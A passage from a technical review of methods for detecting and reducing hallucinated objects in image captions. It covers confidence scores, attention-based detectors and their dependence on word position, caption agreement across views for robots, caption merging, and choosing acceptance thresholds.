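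They also trained a small network, TLC-L, to estimate confidence. To get training examples, they gave the captioner the start of a human caption and had it predict the next word. If the captioner continued "a dog" with "standing" and people had written "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", the prediction counted as wrong. These labels are rough, since "resting" would also count as wrong. The network has an advantage over the captioner because it also receives the words after the one it is judging.

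The table shows the results for the largest OFA model on about 20,000 images.

| Choice of caption | Captions with an absent object | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 2.79% | 144.4 |
| Highest matching score | 2.57% | 126.5 |
| Plain confidence (TLC-A) | 1.81% | 140.7 |
| Learned confidence (TLC-L) | 1.74% | 141.8 |
| Most probable, after training the captioner on TLC-L's data as well | 2.20% | 153.3 |

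On the standard COCO test images, the learned version lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 2.0% to 1.4%, a relative cut of 30%. The plain version needs no training and did almost as well with the largest model, so it is the obvious one to try first.

The method also replaced many captions that had nothing wrong with them. TLC-L changed 5,401 captions, of which about 366 named an absent object before the change and about 152 did afterwards. It therefore made roughly 25 replacements for each hallucination removed. The unnecessary replacements do little harm when another good caption is available, and some were only more cautious, with "vehicle" in place of "car" or "fruit" in place of "apples". If the software deleted captions instead of replacing them, it would lose many good ones.

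Checking only 80 kinds of object also limits what the method can find, as Ben-Kish and colleagues' test of TLC-A on BLIP-2 showed.

### Looking inside the model

Besides word probabilities, a captioner produces attention weights and internal vectors for each word, and several research groups have used these weights and vectors to detect invented objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven methods on six open VLMs. Five of the methods need access to the model's internals, and the other two are NLL and entropy.

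Three of the five compare words with patches. The model's output layer normally turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word. Internal Confidence applies that layer to each patch's vector instead, a technique called the logit lens. If no patch at any layer gives "fork" a high probability, the word is suspect. Contextual Lens checks whether any patch's vector resembles the word's own vector. GLSim combines the word's similarity to the most relevant patches with its similarity to the last token of the prompt, which represents the whole scene.

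The other two use attention. SVAR adds up the attention that a word pays to the image, and treats a low total as suspect. PAS adds up the attention to earlier words of the caption, and treats a high total as suspect. In symbols, for a word $w$ with vector $\mathbf{t}$, and patches with vectors $\mathbf{h}_i$ at layer $l$, three of the suspicion scores are

$$s_{\text{IC}}=1-\max_{l,i}\,\text{softmax}\big(W\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}\big)_w, \qquad s_{\text{CL}}=1-\max_{l,i}\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)},\mathbf{t}^{(l)}\big)$$

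$$s_{\text{SVAR}}=-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{(l,h)}$$

where $W$ is the output layer and $\alpha_i^{(l,h)}$ is the attention to patch $i$ from head $h$, one of the $H$ parallel attention units in each layer.

Each VLM described 5,000 COCO photographs in detail, and CHAIR labelled the objects as real or hallucinated. The researchers scored only the first mention of each object. They also added a baseline that uses only the word's position in the description. The table gives AUROC.

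| Signal | COCO, average of six models | COCO, InstructBLIP | COCO, Qwen3-VL-8B | Objects365, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 70.3% | 81.1% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Internal Confidence | 76.2% | 88.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2% | 86.7% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| GLSim | 79.5% | 86.3% | 64.7% | 71.4% |
| SVAR | 81.3% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
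| PAS | 81.2% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 68.6% |
| Position | 79.7% | 88.5% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Position divided by length | 80.5% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 66.5% |

An object's position in the caption, found by counting words, averaged an AUROC of 79.7% on its own. The best method averaged 81.3%, which is much less impressive beside that baseline. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length beat all seven methods. The gap between position and the best method was wider for Qwen3-VL and on Objects365, where invented objects came less reliably at the end, so the internal signals do add something there.

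### Are the detectors just counting words?

Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so a detector's scores could follow an object's position without depending on it. To test whether the detectors did depend on position, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and deleted all the sentences before them. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with bland ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Both versions remove the earlier content, but only the first moves the object closer to the start of the caption.

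For LLaVA-1.5-13B, suspicion scores fell sharply when the object was moved earlier in the text. After allowing for the lost content, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS, 93% in SVAR, 67% in GLSim and 20% in Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image patches. NLL rose instead, presumably because a word is harder to predict with less text before it.

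The result for PAS follows almost directly from its definition, because PAS adds up attention to earlier caption words and later words have more of them. SVAR has the opposite problem. Each attention head in these models divides a fixed total between the image and the text, so the image tends to get less as the text grows.

A second test replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the original description. A detector that relies on the image should then do no better than guessing. NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence dropped to about that level, and Contextual Lens and GLSim usually ended up slightly above it. SVAR and PAS detected hallucinations about as well without the photograph as with it on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. Both lost accuracy without it on some newer models, including Qwen3-VL. But SVAR depended less on the image with Qwen3.5-9B than with Qwen3-VL,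 so using a newer model doesn't reliably fix the problem.

The blank grey image also helped separate two kinds of hallucination. A hallucination counted as language-based if the model still predicted the same object from the text and the grey image. On these, the five internal methods clearly beat NLL and entropy. That makes sense, because a word that the preceding text makes likely also gets a high probability. On the rest, which depended on the image, NLL and entropy did about as well as the internal methods and better than some of them.

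An object's position in the description stops being a useful sign of hallucination when the order changes. Chen and colleagues told the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which moved hallucinations towards the start. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that appeared in both the new and the original descriptions. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell nearly to the level of guessing, and the three methods that compare words with patches overtook them. The drops were smaller on the newer models.

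Combining the signals worked better than using any one alone. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 5,000 other COCO images and added the signals in groups. They measured the results with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC when errors are rare. Random guessing would score about 0.23, the base rate.

| Signals used, LLaVA-1.5-13B | AUPRC |
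|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position, while the two weakest methods still contributed at the end. AUROC rose from about 83% to 89%. But with Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence added little to the rest.

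### Taking position into account

Zohrabi and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, invented objects got as much image attention as real ones, or more, at most positions in the description. Averaged over all positions, real objects got more, which is why people use attention to detect invented ones.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once the data are split into groups. Suppose that early in a description, real objects get 0.30 of the attention and invented ones 0.32, and that later they get 0.10 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the invented ones come late, real objects average 0.26 and invented ones 0.16, even though real objects get less attention both early and late. Repetition has a similar effect, because first mentions get more attention and descriptions usually mention an invented object only once.

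Their detector, HaloProbe, therefore handles position separately. One network learns from the internal signals, using training data balanced so that position and repetition can't give the answer away. It outputs $f$, the probability that the object is real. A second, very small network outputs $g$, the probability that an object at that position, with that number of mentions, is real. The final estimate is

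$$P(\text{real})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal signals suggest that an object is absent, with $f=0.3$, the estimate is 0.89 when the object is mentioned early in the description, where $g=0.95$. It drops to 0.39 when the object is mentioned late, where $g$ might be 0.6.

HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The accuracy is less striking because accepting every object would have been right about 84.6% of the time. The AUROC isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' results, since HaloProbe's test included repeated mentions.

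Most of the improvement came from using attention in finer detail. The first network receives 4,102 numbers, nearly all of which describe how strongly each attention head in each layer focused on its top 20 patches and how evenly it spread its attention over them. Removing the attention and probability signals lowered AUROC to 81.7%, while removing position and repetition left it at 92.1%. So attention does carry useful information, and averaging it across the model loses much of that information.

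The detector's flags can also be used to improve captions. When GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe had flagged, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL. A score that balances mentions of absent objects against omissions of real ones hardly changed for either model.

A harder test removed the usual pattern by combining invented objects from positions 10 to 30 with real ones from positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe's accuracy dropped to 62.3%, and an ordinary classifier got 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Modelling position explicitly helped, but early hallucinations were still hard to catch.

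Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, also found that real and invented objects got similar amounts of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their method checks what the attended patches contain instead. For each object word, it finds the three patches that got the most attention in layers 20 to 27, decodes them with the logit lens, and looks for a word close in meaning to the one in the caption. When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the patches decoded to "suit" or "lug", which are parts of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a mobile phone from a blurry patch of ground, no decoded word matched.

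On 500 COCO images, this check had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for both SVAR and a version of Internal Confidence. The main comparison has no position baseline, although Chen and colleagues' results suggest it should. Still, the method tests something that should matter, which is whether the model identifies the object in the part of the image linked to the word.

Wang and colleagues then hid the patches the model had attended to and had it describe the picture again. About two-thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, including a "bowl" that came from a vague ceramic-looking area. The rest persisted, including a microwave in a kitchen without one. The split is rough, because a new description can leave an object out for other reasons, but it suggests that even in long descriptions, many errors start from something unclear in the image.

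### What carries over to BLIP

Token confidence has the best direct evidence for captions of about ten words. Petryk and colleagues tested it on short COCO-style captions, and Ben-Kish and colleagues on BLIP-2. The studies of internal signals used detailed descriptions by VLMs, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from how the models work.

Position should help much less, because a ten-word caption has room for two or three objects and a caption of a crop may name only one. Some signal could remain, since Rohrbach and colleagues found that hallucinated objects came at about the sixth word of nine. But in "a grey couch", "couch" is the third word whether or not the image contains one. Repetition won't help either, because short captions rarely mention an object twice. HaloProbe's weak result on early hallucinations is another reason for caution, since nearly all of BLIP's words come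 as early as the first sentence of a long description.

The attention totals should fail on BLIP for a different reason. BLIP's decoder attends to the image in a separate cross-attention step. The weights in that step cover only the image, so they add up to 1 for every word, real or invented, and SVAR would always give the same score. PAS would have little to measure because the decoder's self-attention covers only text. The pattern of cross-attention could still help identify errors, as it did for HaloProbe, but someone would have to train a detector on BLIP's own captions.

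Methods based on the logit lens are also harder to apply to BLIP. In LLaVA, the patch vectors pass through the same layers as the words, so the output layer can partly convert them into words. BLIP's patch vectors never pass through its decoder's layers, and its output layer was not trained to convert them. Internal Confidence and Wang and colleagues' check would probably need an extra trained layer between BLIP's patch vectors and its output layer.

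BLIP-2 with OPT is a better candidate because its language model processes the 32 vectors from the Q-Former along with the caption, so software can compute all seven scores. Every method did well on InstructBLIP, which has a similar design. But position also did well, at 88.5%, so it's hard to know how much of that performance would remain with short captions. The 32 vectors also don't correspond to fixed places in the image, so they can't show which part of a crop led to the word.

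Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and entropy work with any of these models and take almost no extra compute, because the captioner has already computed the probabilities. Cut-offs taken from long descriptions would not suit BLIP's captions, which are so short that almost every word is near the start. A word there may look uncertain only because little text comes before it.

Token confidence is weakest against words that the rest of the caption makes likely, and a blank image could help with those. The software would score the finished caption twice, once with the crop and once with a grey square, and compare the probabilities of each object word:

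$$\Delta_t=\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{crop})-\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{blank})$$

If "broccoli" has a probability of 0.60 with the crop and 0.01 without it, the difference in log probability is 4.1. If "fork" has a probability of 0.45 with the crop and 0.40 without it, the difference is 0.12, and the crop has contributed almost nothing to the word. Sun and colleagues' classifier for LLaVA also did best when it received the difference between runs with and without the image. This takes little extra computation, because the software can encode the grey square once and reuse it for every crop, and the decoder only has to score an existing caption.

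This comparison would still miss errors that come from misreading the image. If the captioner mistakes a dumbbell for a foam roller, the crop makes "foam roller" more likely, so the wrong words get a high score.

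## Does agreement between several captions show that they are right?

Agreement between captions is only weak evidence that they are right, because captions of the same object often share a mistake. Disagreement is more useful. If one caption calls a couch grey and another calls it red, at least one of them is wrong. A robot can easily get extra captions because it often passes the same object several times, and a new view can reveal errors that are not apparent from a single crop. A dumbbell that looks like a foam roller from one end may look like a dumbbell from the side.

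### Four ways to get more captions

Software can get several captions of one object in four ways:

- run the same captioner on the same crop again, with random sampling
- run different captioners on the same crop
- run the captioner on altered copies of the image
- run the captioner on views of the object from different positions

Resampling shows only how uncertain the captioner is. Beam search gives the same caption every time for an unchanged crop, so ten identical captions from it are no more evidence than one. With random sampling, a captioner that gives "red" a probability of 0.97 has about a 74% chance ($0.97^{10}$) of writing "red" in all ten captions, whatever colour the couch is.

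Different captioners may make different mistakes, which is also why averaging two judge models helped. BLIP and BLIP-2 are a poor pair to compare for agreement, though, because BLIP-2's training data included captions generated by BLIP.

Altered copies and new views change the pixels, so an error caused by a shadow or an awkward angle may disappear. A new view usually changes them more than an altered copy does, but the software has to identify both crops as the same object.

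### How to measure agreement

Two captions can agree while sharing few words, as "a grey couch" and "a sofa with grey cushions" do. Software therefore often compares sentence embeddings. A network such as SBERT turns each caption into a vector, and captions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For $n$ captions with vectors $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n$, one measure of agreement is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

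$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

Suppose a robot has ten captions of one grey sofa. Seven describe a grey sofa, and the other three describe a bed, a table and a cat. Say the similarity is 0.9 between any two of the seven and 0.3 for every other pair. Ten captions make 45 pairs, 21 of them among the seven, so

$$\bar{s}=\frac{21\times 0.9+24\times 0.3}{45}=0.58$$

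The average can hide how the captions are split. If five captions described a grey sofa and five a white bed, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between them, the average would be almost the same, at 0.57. Averaging each caption's similarity to the other nine distinguishes the two cases. Each of the seven gets 0.70 and the others get 0.30 in the first case, while all ten get 0.57 in the second.

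Comparing embeddings can also miss small contradictions. "A grey sofa" and "a red sofa" are close in meaning, so their embeddings will probably be very similar, even though both captions can't be right about a sofa of one colour. "A sofa under a window" and "a sofa with two pillows" may get a lower similarity score even if both are true.

### One object from many sides

Galliena and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of agreement for an agent exploring simulated copies of real buildings from the Gibson and HM3D collections. The agent took 300 steps in each building. Mask2Former detected six kinds of household object, and a captioner described the crop of each detected object.

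The software used depth measurements to place the detections in a 3D map made of small cubes, or voxels. It gave each voxel its most likely label, joined neighbouring voxels with the same label into objects, and collected all the captions for each object.

The test set had more than 8,800 images. According to the supplement by Galliena and colleagues, these covered 160 objects, or about 55 images per object. The researchers looked at several views of each object and wrote one short caption for it.

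For this part they used CoCa, a captioner about a tenth the size of BLIP-2. In the Gibson buildings, 75% of the data had a similarity below 0.6, regardless of how the agent explored. If the numbers in the sofa example are realistic, the captions for most objects agreed about as much as the ten in that example, or less.

The captions could disagree without most of them being wrong, because different crops of a sofa can include different pillows, walls and neighbouring furniture. But some captions that CoCa and BLIP-2 produced before any further training were clearly wrong, mentioning a cat, a television or a bird's feathers that weren't in the images.

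The researchers compared three ways of exploring. The agent could go to random places, head for the edges of the area it had mapped, or follow a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the total disagreement between captions of the same object as the reward. The learned policy usually led the agent to objects whose captions disagreed more, which provided harder examples for the next step.

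### Three ways to merge the captions

A robot's map usually needs one description per object. Galliena and colleagues compared three ways of getting one from a set of conflicting captions.

*IC3* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten captions of one image from a captioner and had GPT-3 combine them into a detailed sentence. GPT-3 didn't receive the image, but its prompt included a warning that the captions might be incorrect and an instruction to say when it was unsure.

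IC3 was better at adding detail than at removing errors. When people compared its merged captions with BLIP-2's ordinary ones, they found the merged caption more helpful 52% of the time and the ordinary one 37% of the time. They rated the two about equally correct, preferring the merged caption 44% of the time and the ordinary one 43%. With BLIP, they rated the merged caption more correct 43% of the time and the ordinary one 36%.

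The second method, ECO, selects one of the existing captions. *Technical Report of NICE Challenge at CVPR 2024* describes how a team built it for a contest with 20,000 images and about 60 captions per image, written by different models. ECO adds up the image-text cosines from five models, including BLIP-2. It then calculates a consensus score, which is the CIDEr score a caption would get if the other captions were the human references. A caption made of phrases that many others share does well. After putting both scores on a common scale, ECO combines them:

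$$S=3.52\,S_{\text{match}}+S_{\text{consensus}}$$

The large weight on the image match lets a good match outweigh consensus. Suppose caption A scores 1.0 for its match and 0.2 for consensus, while caption B scores −0.2 and 2.0. B would win by 1.8 to 1.2 with equal weights, but A wins by 3.7 to 1.3 with ECO's weights.

The consensus score also depends on which captions are included. ECO leaves out captions with fewer than five words, more than three commas or more than two full stops, as well as the half with the lowest BLIP-2 matching scores. The table shows how closely the chosen captions resembled captions written by people. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions.

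| How the caption was chosen | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Match scores alone | 176.8 | 30.1 |
| Consensus alone, all captions voting | 193.0 | 30.1 |
| Consensus alone, after filtering | 202.9 | 31.2 |
| Both, equal weights | 212.4 | 32.4 |
| Both, ECO's weights | 218.5 | 33.5 |

Consensus beat the match scores by 26 points on CIDEr but only about one point on SPICE. The CIDEr result overstates its advantage, because the consensus score is itself a version of CIDEr. Combining the two was better on both measures, which makes sense because the consensus score depends only on the text, and the match scores add information about the image.

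Galliena and colleagues developed the third method. Their software counts how often each caption occurs for an object, then gives the captions and their counts to the language model Llama 3, along with several worked examples. Llama 3 writes one caption of at most 20 words, favouring the most frequent details. For example, five captions of "a red apple on a table", three of "a shiny red apple" and a few shorter ones become "a shiny red apple on a table".

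The next table gives the results for BLIP-2's captions. Each figure is the SBERT similarity between the merged caption and the human-written one, multiplied by 100.

| Buildings | How the agent explored | IC3 | ECO | Summary with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | Random places | 56.7 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Gibson | Edges of the map | 57.0 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Gibson | Seeking disagreement | 60.7 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
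| HM3D | Random places | 56.9 | 73.3 | 70.2 |
| HM3D | Edges of the map | 19.3 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| HM3D | Seeking disagreement | 44.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 |

ECO won in two of the six settings. With CoCa's captions, it won in one of six, by 74.4 to 74.0. Across all twelve, the summary with counts averaged 72.5 and ECO 71.4, so the summary's advantage is small by this measure. The summary scored higher on SPICE in at least two of the three settings that ECO won.

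The choice of language model could also reverse the ranking. In the last setting in the table, Galliena and colleagues got 72.1 with Mistral-7B instead of Llama 3, slightly below ECO.

The summary prompt also states that the language model has the correct object class, although the published template has fields only for captions and counts. If the software did supply the class, the summary had an unfair advantage, because knowing that the object is a couch settles many of the worst disagreements between captions.

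IC3 scores low partly because it writes long sentences full of "possibly", while the human captions were short. In Chan and colleagues' own tests, merging lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 1.32 to 0.33, even though people preferred the merged captions. But Galliena and colleagues found that IC3 carried wrong details from individual captions into its summaries, which is a more serious problem for a robot.

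### Training the captioner on the merged captions

Galliena and colleagues then used the merged captions as training data. They fine-tuned each captioner to write the same caption for every view of an object. In one version they added a triplet loss, which acts on the image features. For a view $a$, another view $p$ of the same object and a view $n$ of a different object, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\{d(a,p)-d(a,n)+2,\;0\}$$

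where $d$ is the distance between two sets of features. If the second view of the couch is at distance 3 and a bed is at distance 4, the loss is 1. It reaches zero only when the bed is at least 2 further away than the couch's other view, so training pushes the captioner to treat views of one object alike.

The supplement by Galliena and colleagues gives these results for CoCa with the triplet loss. The figures are again similarities to the human captions.

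| Training data from | Gibson | HM3D |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| Random places | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Edges of the map | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Seeking disagreement | 63.2 | 72.2 |

Most versions gained about ten points. The version that sought disagreement did not, which is odd because seeking disagreement had produced the best merged captions for CoCa in Gibson. The training settings may be the reason, since giving the triplet loss five times as much weight raised its score from 63.2 to 70.9.

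BLIP-2 gained less. In Gibson, its score rose from 64.5 to 67.4 after training with the triplet loss on data from random places, and to 69.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on data from the edges of the map. ChatGPT with o1 scored 70.9 on the same test without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also helped with partly hidden objects. On 50 hand-picked images, it raised the similarity between the model's captions and the human captions from 73.9 to 77.6 for BLIP-2 and from 68.7 to 74.0 for CoCa.

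CoCa's captions of the same object also agreed more with one another after fine-tuning, as expected, since the training rewarded agreement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it was before. If most of the original captions called a bedside cabinet a fridge, the fine-tuned captioner has learned to call it a fridge from every angle.

### Giving the captioner a memory

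In March 2026, Galliena and colleagues published EPOS-VLM, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-2B that merges captions while the agent is still exploring. For each object, the software stores a number, a position, every caption so far, and how many times each caption has occurred. It gives the model this memory as text, along with the current camera image and a map. The model identifies which detected objects are already in memory, captions the detected objects, and chooses the agent's next move.

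The memory is small. It stayed under 10 kilobytes, while the earlier 3D map grew to around a gigabyte.

The table gives results for HM3D. The first column is similarity to the human caption, and the second is the average similarity between captions of the same object.

| Captioner | Similarity to human caption | Agreement across views |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| CoCa | 57.5 | 57.9 |
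| Florence | 59.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| InternVL | 61.2 | 55.2 |
| The 2025 system | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| EPOS-VLM without memory | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| EPOS-VLM | 77.1 | 89.4 |

Among the five captioners used as released, BLIP-2's captions agreed with each other the most but resembled the human captions the least, so choosing a captioner by its consistency would have selected the worst one. InternVL's captions were the closest to the human captions but ranked fourth on agreement. The differences between the captioners are small.

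Memory improved both figures a great deal, but some of the increase in agreement is automatic because the model reads its earlier captions before it writes the next one. If it has already called an object "a black leather couch" three times, a fourth "black leather couch" adds little evidence that the description is right. Software that needs independent evidence would have to use captions written without the memory.

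The same paper has the strongest evidence on how to merge captions. To make training data for EPOS-VLM, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-30B the caption counts and several crops of the object, chosen to show as much of its surface as possible. The merged captions had a similarity of 78.3 to the human ones, compared with 73.0 for the text-only summary with counts, 72.2 for ECO and 57.9 for IC3. Part of the improvement may come from the larger and newer model, but the images also give it a way to correct a wrong majority.

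All of these results come from simulated buildings where nothing moves and the sensors are perfect. A real robot would make more mistakes about which captions belong together.

### Changing the picture on purpose

Software testers use a related method, called metamorphic testing, to find faults when nobody knows the right answer. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check whether the output changes as expected. For a captioner, a tester could paste a dog into a photograph and check that the new caption mentions it. An older tool, MetaIC, inserts objects this way, and another, ROME, removes them.

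Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SPOLRE*, instead rearranged the objects already in the picture. The rule is that the kinds and numbers of objects in the caption should stay the same. Their tool works like this:

1. It finds the outline of each object and fills in any part that another object hides.
2. It shifts, rotates, resizes or mirrors randomly chosen objects.
3. An image generator draws a new picture from the rearranged outlines.
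4. The captioner describes the new picture.
5. The tool extracts the objects and numbers from the caption and flags any mismatch with the human captions of the original photograph.

The tool made 10,000 pictures from 200 COCO photographs and tested seven captioning systems on all of them. Two people checked the flagged captions and found that 2,957 of 3,654 flags were right for BLIP (81%) and 3,505 of 3,931 for BLIP-2 (89%). MetaIC's better version scored slightly higher on BLIP (83%) but lower on BLIP-2 (76%).

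At least 30% of BLIP's captions and 35% of BLIP-2's had a confirmed fault. These rates count omissions as well as hallucinations. Across the seven systems, 53% of the faults were omissions, such as leaving out the couch in a living room, while 38% were wrong objects and 9% were wrong numbers. The pictures were also stranger than ordinary photographs, since random changes can leave a chair tilted or much too large. Nobody checked the captions that passed, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

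SPOLRE can catch a mistake that the captioner makes every time, because it compares each caption with human-written ones. MetaIC and ROME compare the captions of the original and altered pictures, so an error unrelated to the alteration can go undetected if it appears in both. A robot has no human-written caption for its image crop, so it could use only the kind of comparison that MetaIC and ROME make.

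A simple version for crops would be to caption the crop and its mirror image. The object, its colour and the number of items should stay the same, while "left" and "right" should swap. This needs only one more caption and no image generator. None of these studies tested it on BLIP, and it would give false alarms when the caption includes text from the image, because mirrored writing is hard to read.

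### Errors that most captions share

Voting works well when mistakes are independent. Suppose each of nine captions has a 30% chance of being wrong about an object. The chance that five or more are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{9-k}\approx 0.10$$

so a majority vote cuts the error rate from 30% to about 10%, or less if the wrong captions also disagree with each other. But for a difficult object that each caption gets wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Voting then makes things worse.

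In practice, a captioner's mistakes tend to cluster on particular objects. In an extreme case, it would give the same wrong caption from every angle for three objects in ten and caption the rest correctly. The captions for each object would then all agree, but they would be wrong for 30% of the objects.

Galliena and colleagues assume in their summary with counts that wrong captions are a minority. They list as a limitation that the method produces a wrong caption when most of the originals repeat the same mistake, but they don't report how often that happened.

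An error that appears in only a minority of the captions can also end up in the merged caption if the merging step doesn't take a majority vote. Chan and colleagues describe a photograph of a bathroom for which three of BLIP's ten captions mentioned a cat that wasn't there. GPT-3 kept the cat when it merged them, writing that "there may be a cat present". The word "may" conveys the uncertainty, but a program that extracts only the object words would ignore it and add a cat to its map.

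Deleting everything that fewer than half of the captions mention would have removed this cat, but it would also remove many real objects, because short captions leave out most of what is in a picture. The other seven captions omitted the cat but did not contradict it. Counting works better for details on which captions give competing answers, such as the colour of the sofa.

Even then, the merger has to detect that the alternatives conflict. If half the captions mention a dog and half mention a cat, IC3 may report both animals when there is only one. Chan and colleagues found the same problem with a plate of food that the captioner couldn't identify. The summary listed a sandwich and coffee, possibly with French toast or meat. They suggest regenerating the summary if it has more than seven commas, which is a crude but quick test for this kind of list.

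### When disagreement is a sound alarm

A contradiction between two captions proves that at least one is wrong only if both describe the same object in the same state. EPOS-VLM matched objects correctly 93% of the time in simulation, so some apparent contradictions will come from treating two chairs as one. Others will come from real changes, such as someone switching on a television.

Captions can also differ in wording without seriously disagreeing. In one example from Galliena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL called the same object a "sofa", a "couch" and an "armchair". The first two mean the same thing, and the third is at most a small error. A drop in average similarity doesn't show whether the captions differ in this way or contain a serious mistake, so it is better to compare them claim by claim. In a sample memory entry from the same paper, six of seven captions describe an object as a couch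 and one describes it as a chair, but all seven describe it as black leather. The software could flag the kind of object as uncertain and keep the colour and material.

A real contradiction between captions shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The majority may still be right, so a contradiction is a reason to look again before deleting anything. A robot can do that by moving. *Explore and Tell* (2023) proposed an agent that navigates to reduce ambiguity, because captioners such as BLIP often fail when the viewpoint is poor. EPOS-VLM learned to return to objects whose captions were inconsistent. Its captions had a similarity of 77.1 to the human ones when it chose its own route, compared with 74.0 when it went to random places.

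A program that operates a computer can't do this. OmniParser's three-dot icon looks the same every time, and mirroring it still gives three dots. Ten captions of that crop could all be "loading indicator", and their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond the first caption.

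## When should a caption be accepted, rejected or checked again?

Whether the software should accept a caption, reject it or check it again depends on the caption's score on a check, how often the captioner is wrong, and what the agent is about to do. For example, a caption can be reliable enough for a robot to move a box across the room, but not for it to crush the box.

### What the base rate does

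Suppose an error detector catches 80% of wrong captions and also flags 20% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 captions from a weak captioner, which gets 250 wrong, and 1,000 from a better one, which gets 65 wrong. The two captioners' error rates are close to the highest and lowest in HalDec-Bench.

| | 250 wrong | 65 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions flagged | 200 | 52 |
| Right captions flagged | 150 | 187 |
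| Captions accepted | 650 | 761 |
| Accepted captions that are wrong | 50 (7.7%) | 13 (1.7%) |
| Flags that are correct | 57% | 22% |

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. If $t$ is the share of wrong captions that the detector catches and $f$ is the share of right ones it flags, then

$$\text{odds}(\text{wrong}\mid\text{flagged})=\text{odds}(\text{wrong})\cdot\frac{t}{f},\qquad \text{odds}(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\text{odds}(\text{wrong})\cdot\frac{1-t}{1-f}$$

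Here a flag multiplies the odds that a caption is wrong by four, and acceptance divides them by four. For the weak captioner, the odds start at 1 to 3, so they become 4 to 3 after a flag and 1 to 12 after acceptance.

The detector is equally accurate on both captioners, but deleting every flagged caption removes three to four correct captions for each wrong one when the better captioner is used. With the weak captioner, it removes fewer correct captions than wrong ones. The difference is probably larger in practice, because better captioners make subtler errors. A developer who replaces BLIP with a newer model and keeps the old check should expect most of the check's flags to be false alarms.

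### Setting a threshold from the agent's own images

To choose a threshold, a developer can collect a few hundred crops from the agent's own camera or screen, caption them, and have people label each caption right or wrong. The software then scores the captions and calculates how many it would accept at each of a range of thresholds, and what share of those are wrong. The developer picks the loosest threshold that keeps this share below a limit.

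A rule for accepting captions can limit the errors that reach the agent. Petryk and colleagues did this by requiring 99% of accepted objects to be real. Hsu and colleagues instead fixed the share of correct mentions that a detector flags, and Saito and colleagues kept one fifth of the sentences. With the last two rules, the error rate among accepted captions depends on how many captions were wrong to begin with.

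A small sample can make a threshold look safer than it is. If the software accepts 100 labelled captions and three are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the 90% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 6.6%. Even with no mistakes among $n$ accepted captions, the limit is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.1^{1/n}$$

It takes 45 accepted captions without an error to bring this below 5%, and 230 to bring it below 1%.

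Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, correct for this by dividing the allowed 10% chance of a false assurance among the thresholds they try. With 17 thresholds, the number of faultless captions required rises from 45 to 101.

The labelled captions also need to be independent. Fifty crops of one couch are closer to one example than to fifty, because their captions tend to share mistakes. Xu and colleagues used only one claim per image for their guarantees. For a robot, one crop per object, taken from many rooms, would be safer.

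### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal methods add a formal guarantee to this procedure. They work with any score, because a poor one only makes them reject more captions.

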